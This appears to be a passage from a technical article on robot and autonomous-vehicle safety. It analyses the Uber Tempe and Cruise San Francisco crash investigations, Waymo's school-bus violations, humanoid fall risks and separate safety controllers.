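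An automated loop of this kind can also overfit in the way Booth and colleagues describe, especially if it tests every candidate with the same algorithm and discount factor. Training a new agent on the final reward with a different algorithm would be a useful check. The crash-rate calculation takes less computation because it needs only three totals and no training, and it works equally well on code written by a language model.

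Tabbara and colleagues found that the vision-language models they tested often missed violations when judging whether a robot had obeyed its constraints. A designer who has a language model write a safety rule therefore needs some other way to check that the robot follows it.

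## What records of robots and vehicles in service show

Researchers chose the conditions in all the experiments described so far. When a machine injures somebody on a public road, investigators can reconstruct what its software did in unplanned conditions. Their reports help to show which part of the decision failed: perception, the model that predicts how the surroundings will move, the objective, a constraint or the horizon. In the two best-documented cases, both involving cars, investigators found no broken hardware, and the software responded largely as its designers had specified.

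### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, described the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

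| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
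| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and moving at 71 km/h. Gentle braking at 1.8 m/s² from that point would have stopped it in time. The system didn't brake because it didn't predict that she would enter the car's lane.

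The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why. The system predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned according to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of following that lane. The system gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system ignored its earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. A straight line through her recorded positions, without any classification, would probably have predicted the crossing better. The designers had also not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

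The first failure was therefore in the prediction model, which couldn't handle unstable classifications from perception. The second was in the rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

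After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would only slow down gradually and sound an alert. In the second case the optimisation problem was infeasible, and the fallback braked less than a feasible plan would have. Under this rule, a slower impact counted as no better than a fast one. Scoring a collision by its kinetic energy, as Censi and colleagues suggested, would have favoured braking as hard as possible.

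The limits on braking were also a problem. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at just under 70 km/h. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at once under those limits, it would still have hit her at 50 to 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With those changes, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h by the same calculation.

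The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors.

Uber had relied on the operator to enforce a constraint that its software didn't. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

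Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software, which it said recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence about the faster road in Tempe.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody on board. It hit her at 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the events in a partly redacted review, which Cruise (2024) released with a law firm's report on the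 company's dealings with regulators.

The fallback went wrong in several steps.

1. The collision detector registered an impact and used the last tracked positions to work out which side of the car had been involved. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors had a view only of the woman's raised leg. The detector concluded that she was at the side of the car, when she was in front of it.
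2. For a frontal impact, the software would have ordered an emergency stop. For a side impact, it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane.
3. The car braked to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position.
4. A twentieth of a second later the car moved off again, and it reached 12 km/h.
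5. The woman's body resisted the motion and made a wheel slip. The software responded to the mismatch between the wheels by stopping the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to identify her consistently didn't affect its response. The decisive error was in locating her, although an accurate map might also have kept the car still. A side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time, but the software never tracked them after the impact.

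Engineers call the end state of such a routine a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. The end state plays the same role as a terminal condition in MPC. Coming to rest was always safe for the cart, but a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Designers therefore prefer a stop at the edge of the road, which the car has to drive to. That drive is safe only if nobody is under or next to the car, which is doubtful after a collision.

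A simple comparison shows how confident the software would need to be. Let $B$ be the harm from blocking a lane for a short time, $H$ the harm from driving on with a person trapped underneath, and $p$ the probability that somebody is there. Moving is the better choice only if

$$p\,H<B .$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $B$, the car should stay where it is unless $p$ is below 1 in 10,000. Few sensors could justify that much confidence just after an impact with a possible pedestrian. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within 5 seconds, but the car was already moving. He thinks public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

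The prediction model had also failed before the impact. Almost 5 seconds earlier, the software's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planner compared each path with the robotaxi's own route but didn't check whether the other car and the pedestrian might hit each other.

Figures in Cruise's technical review show that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting the woman if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact. It sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact, although the first collision had happened 2.9 seconds before contact. These figures support Koopman's argument that the robotaxi had time to stop. The review nevertheless concludes that it might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

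Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi had approached the crosswalk. While the woman was walking across its lane, it accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A hard limit on speed in that situation would have prevented the acceleration, whatever the model predicted.

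Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update and said that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened its investigation to find out whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. Cruise had shut down its business by the time the agency closed the case.

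### Stopped school buses

Some failures involve a rule that is easy to write down. US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and to wait until the signals end. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. The car had stopped, then driven round the front of the bus.

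By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Several came after Waymo said it had updated its software. In December, the company filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles. The district then reported more cases, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

A planner can treat the rule as a hard constraint, but the car still has to detect the signals and determine when they have ended. A car that stops correctly and then stops detecting the school bus's stop arm may move off too early. The Legislated Planner was tested on a simpler version of this problem in simulation, where a single green sign changed what was legal. The repeated violations in Austin suggest that Waymo's first fix didn't cover all the situations in which its cars made the mistake. It is unclear from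 the violations whether the remaining errors came from perception or from how the planner applied the rule.

### Missing counts and hidden objectives

Agencies mostly investigate incidents that injure someone or attract attention, so their reports are a poor basis for estimating how often machines fail. According to figures the NTSB obtained, Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times and had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all locations. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. These figures don't give a crash rate because they don't include the distance driven.

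Even when the distance driven is known, the number of injuries may be uncertain. The law firm's report for Cruise describes the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but NHTSA lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The counts may cover different periods or use different definitions, but neither document explains the difference.

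The companies under investigation also supply much of the evidence. Managers from Uber and Volvo belonged to the NTSB group that wrote the automation report, and Uber provided the recorded data. Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

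The biggest gap in the public records is the planner's objective. Exponent's description of Cruise's planner is almost entirely blacked out, and the NTSB published Uber's braking limits but not how its planner weighed progress against risk. Knox and colleagues could calculate the crash rates implied by driving rewards because researchers had published the rewards' values, but nobody outside the companies can do the same for the Cruise and Uber cars. Investigators can find the moment when a car misclassified a pedestrian in its recorded data, but a weight that is slightly too low is harder to spot because it affects every decision rather than causing a single event. Investigations may therefore make perception errors look more common, relative to bad objectives, than they are.

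### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can fall back on cutting the power and letting the brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms. A stiff robot 1.7 metres tall, falling from a lean of one degree, reaches the floor in just under two seconds, and its head lands at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A limp robot would fold up and fall differently, but its weight could still injure somebody.

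In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram two-legged robot tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint. If it can't, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. This is a more sensible outcome than cutting power immediately, but it depends on enough motors and sensors still working, and the founder's description is not test evidence.

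The same report mentions two mishaps that spread widely online. One humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The report doesn't give a technical cause for either. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid.

That statement is hard to interpret without knowing how long the robots have worked near people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put 2024 shipments of humanoids at about 2,500 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Shipments are a poor measure of hours of use, and some robots work where people can't reach them. For example, the US company Agility's humanoids in a car-parts factory operate inside a Plexiglas cage.

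Suppose 10,000 humanoids had each spent 100 hours close to people, a million hours in all, without a serious injury. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this record would still be compatible with a rate as high as one serious injury every 330,000 hours, or about one every 170 years of full-time work. The real number of hours is unknown, and some injuries might not be reported to the manufacturer.

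An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on the dangers of robots that lose their balance and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. If shipments grow as projected, many humanoid robots will be in use before the standard is published. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer covered standards.

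### Separate safety controllers

Some companies put the safety functions on a separate computer. The main computer runs the large networks and planners that choose the robot's actions. A smaller one monitors the sensors and the robot's condition, and can slow or stop the robot independently of the main computer. This simple safety filter usually replaces a dangerous action with a stop rather than with the nearest safe alternative.

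NVIDIA sells a computing module for robots, IGX Thor, that includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the main computing hardware. NVIDIA says the island can meet SIL 3, the second-strictest of four levels in an international standard for safety electronics. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 3 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. NVIDIA also announced that Agility is building the module into its system for detecting people. These are NVIDIA's own claims about its product, and the announcement gives no injury or detection rates from robots in use.

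The SIL 3 figure covers failures of the safety function's electronics, but not how often a working detection network misses a person. Neither the Tempe car nor the San Francisco car had a known hardware failure, so more reliable electronics alone would not have prevented either accident.

A second controller can help with perception errors if it uses different sensors. NVIDIA offers software that supplements the robot's own cameras with others mounted around the workplace. Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that similarly combine information from several sources. Amit Goel, who directs NVIDIA's robotics ecosystem, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety computer and the main one need to communicate often. That gives the safety computer more context but can make it less independent, and the second check adds little if both computers rely on the same wrong classification.

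The two computers also need a rule for which one controls the brakes. Volvo's emergency braking was already a separate safety system, but Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving.

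For a two-legged robot, the safety controller also has to choose a fallback. It can't simply cut the power, because the robot would fall, and a controlled descent needs working motors and balance software. The safety controller must either contain that software itself, which makes it harder to verify, or rely on the main computer it is supposed to check. Some manufacturers avoid the problem by putting the robot on wheels. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder claims that the robot "will not fall". If he is right, cutting the power becomes a reasonable fallback, though the robot may still drop whatever it is carrying.
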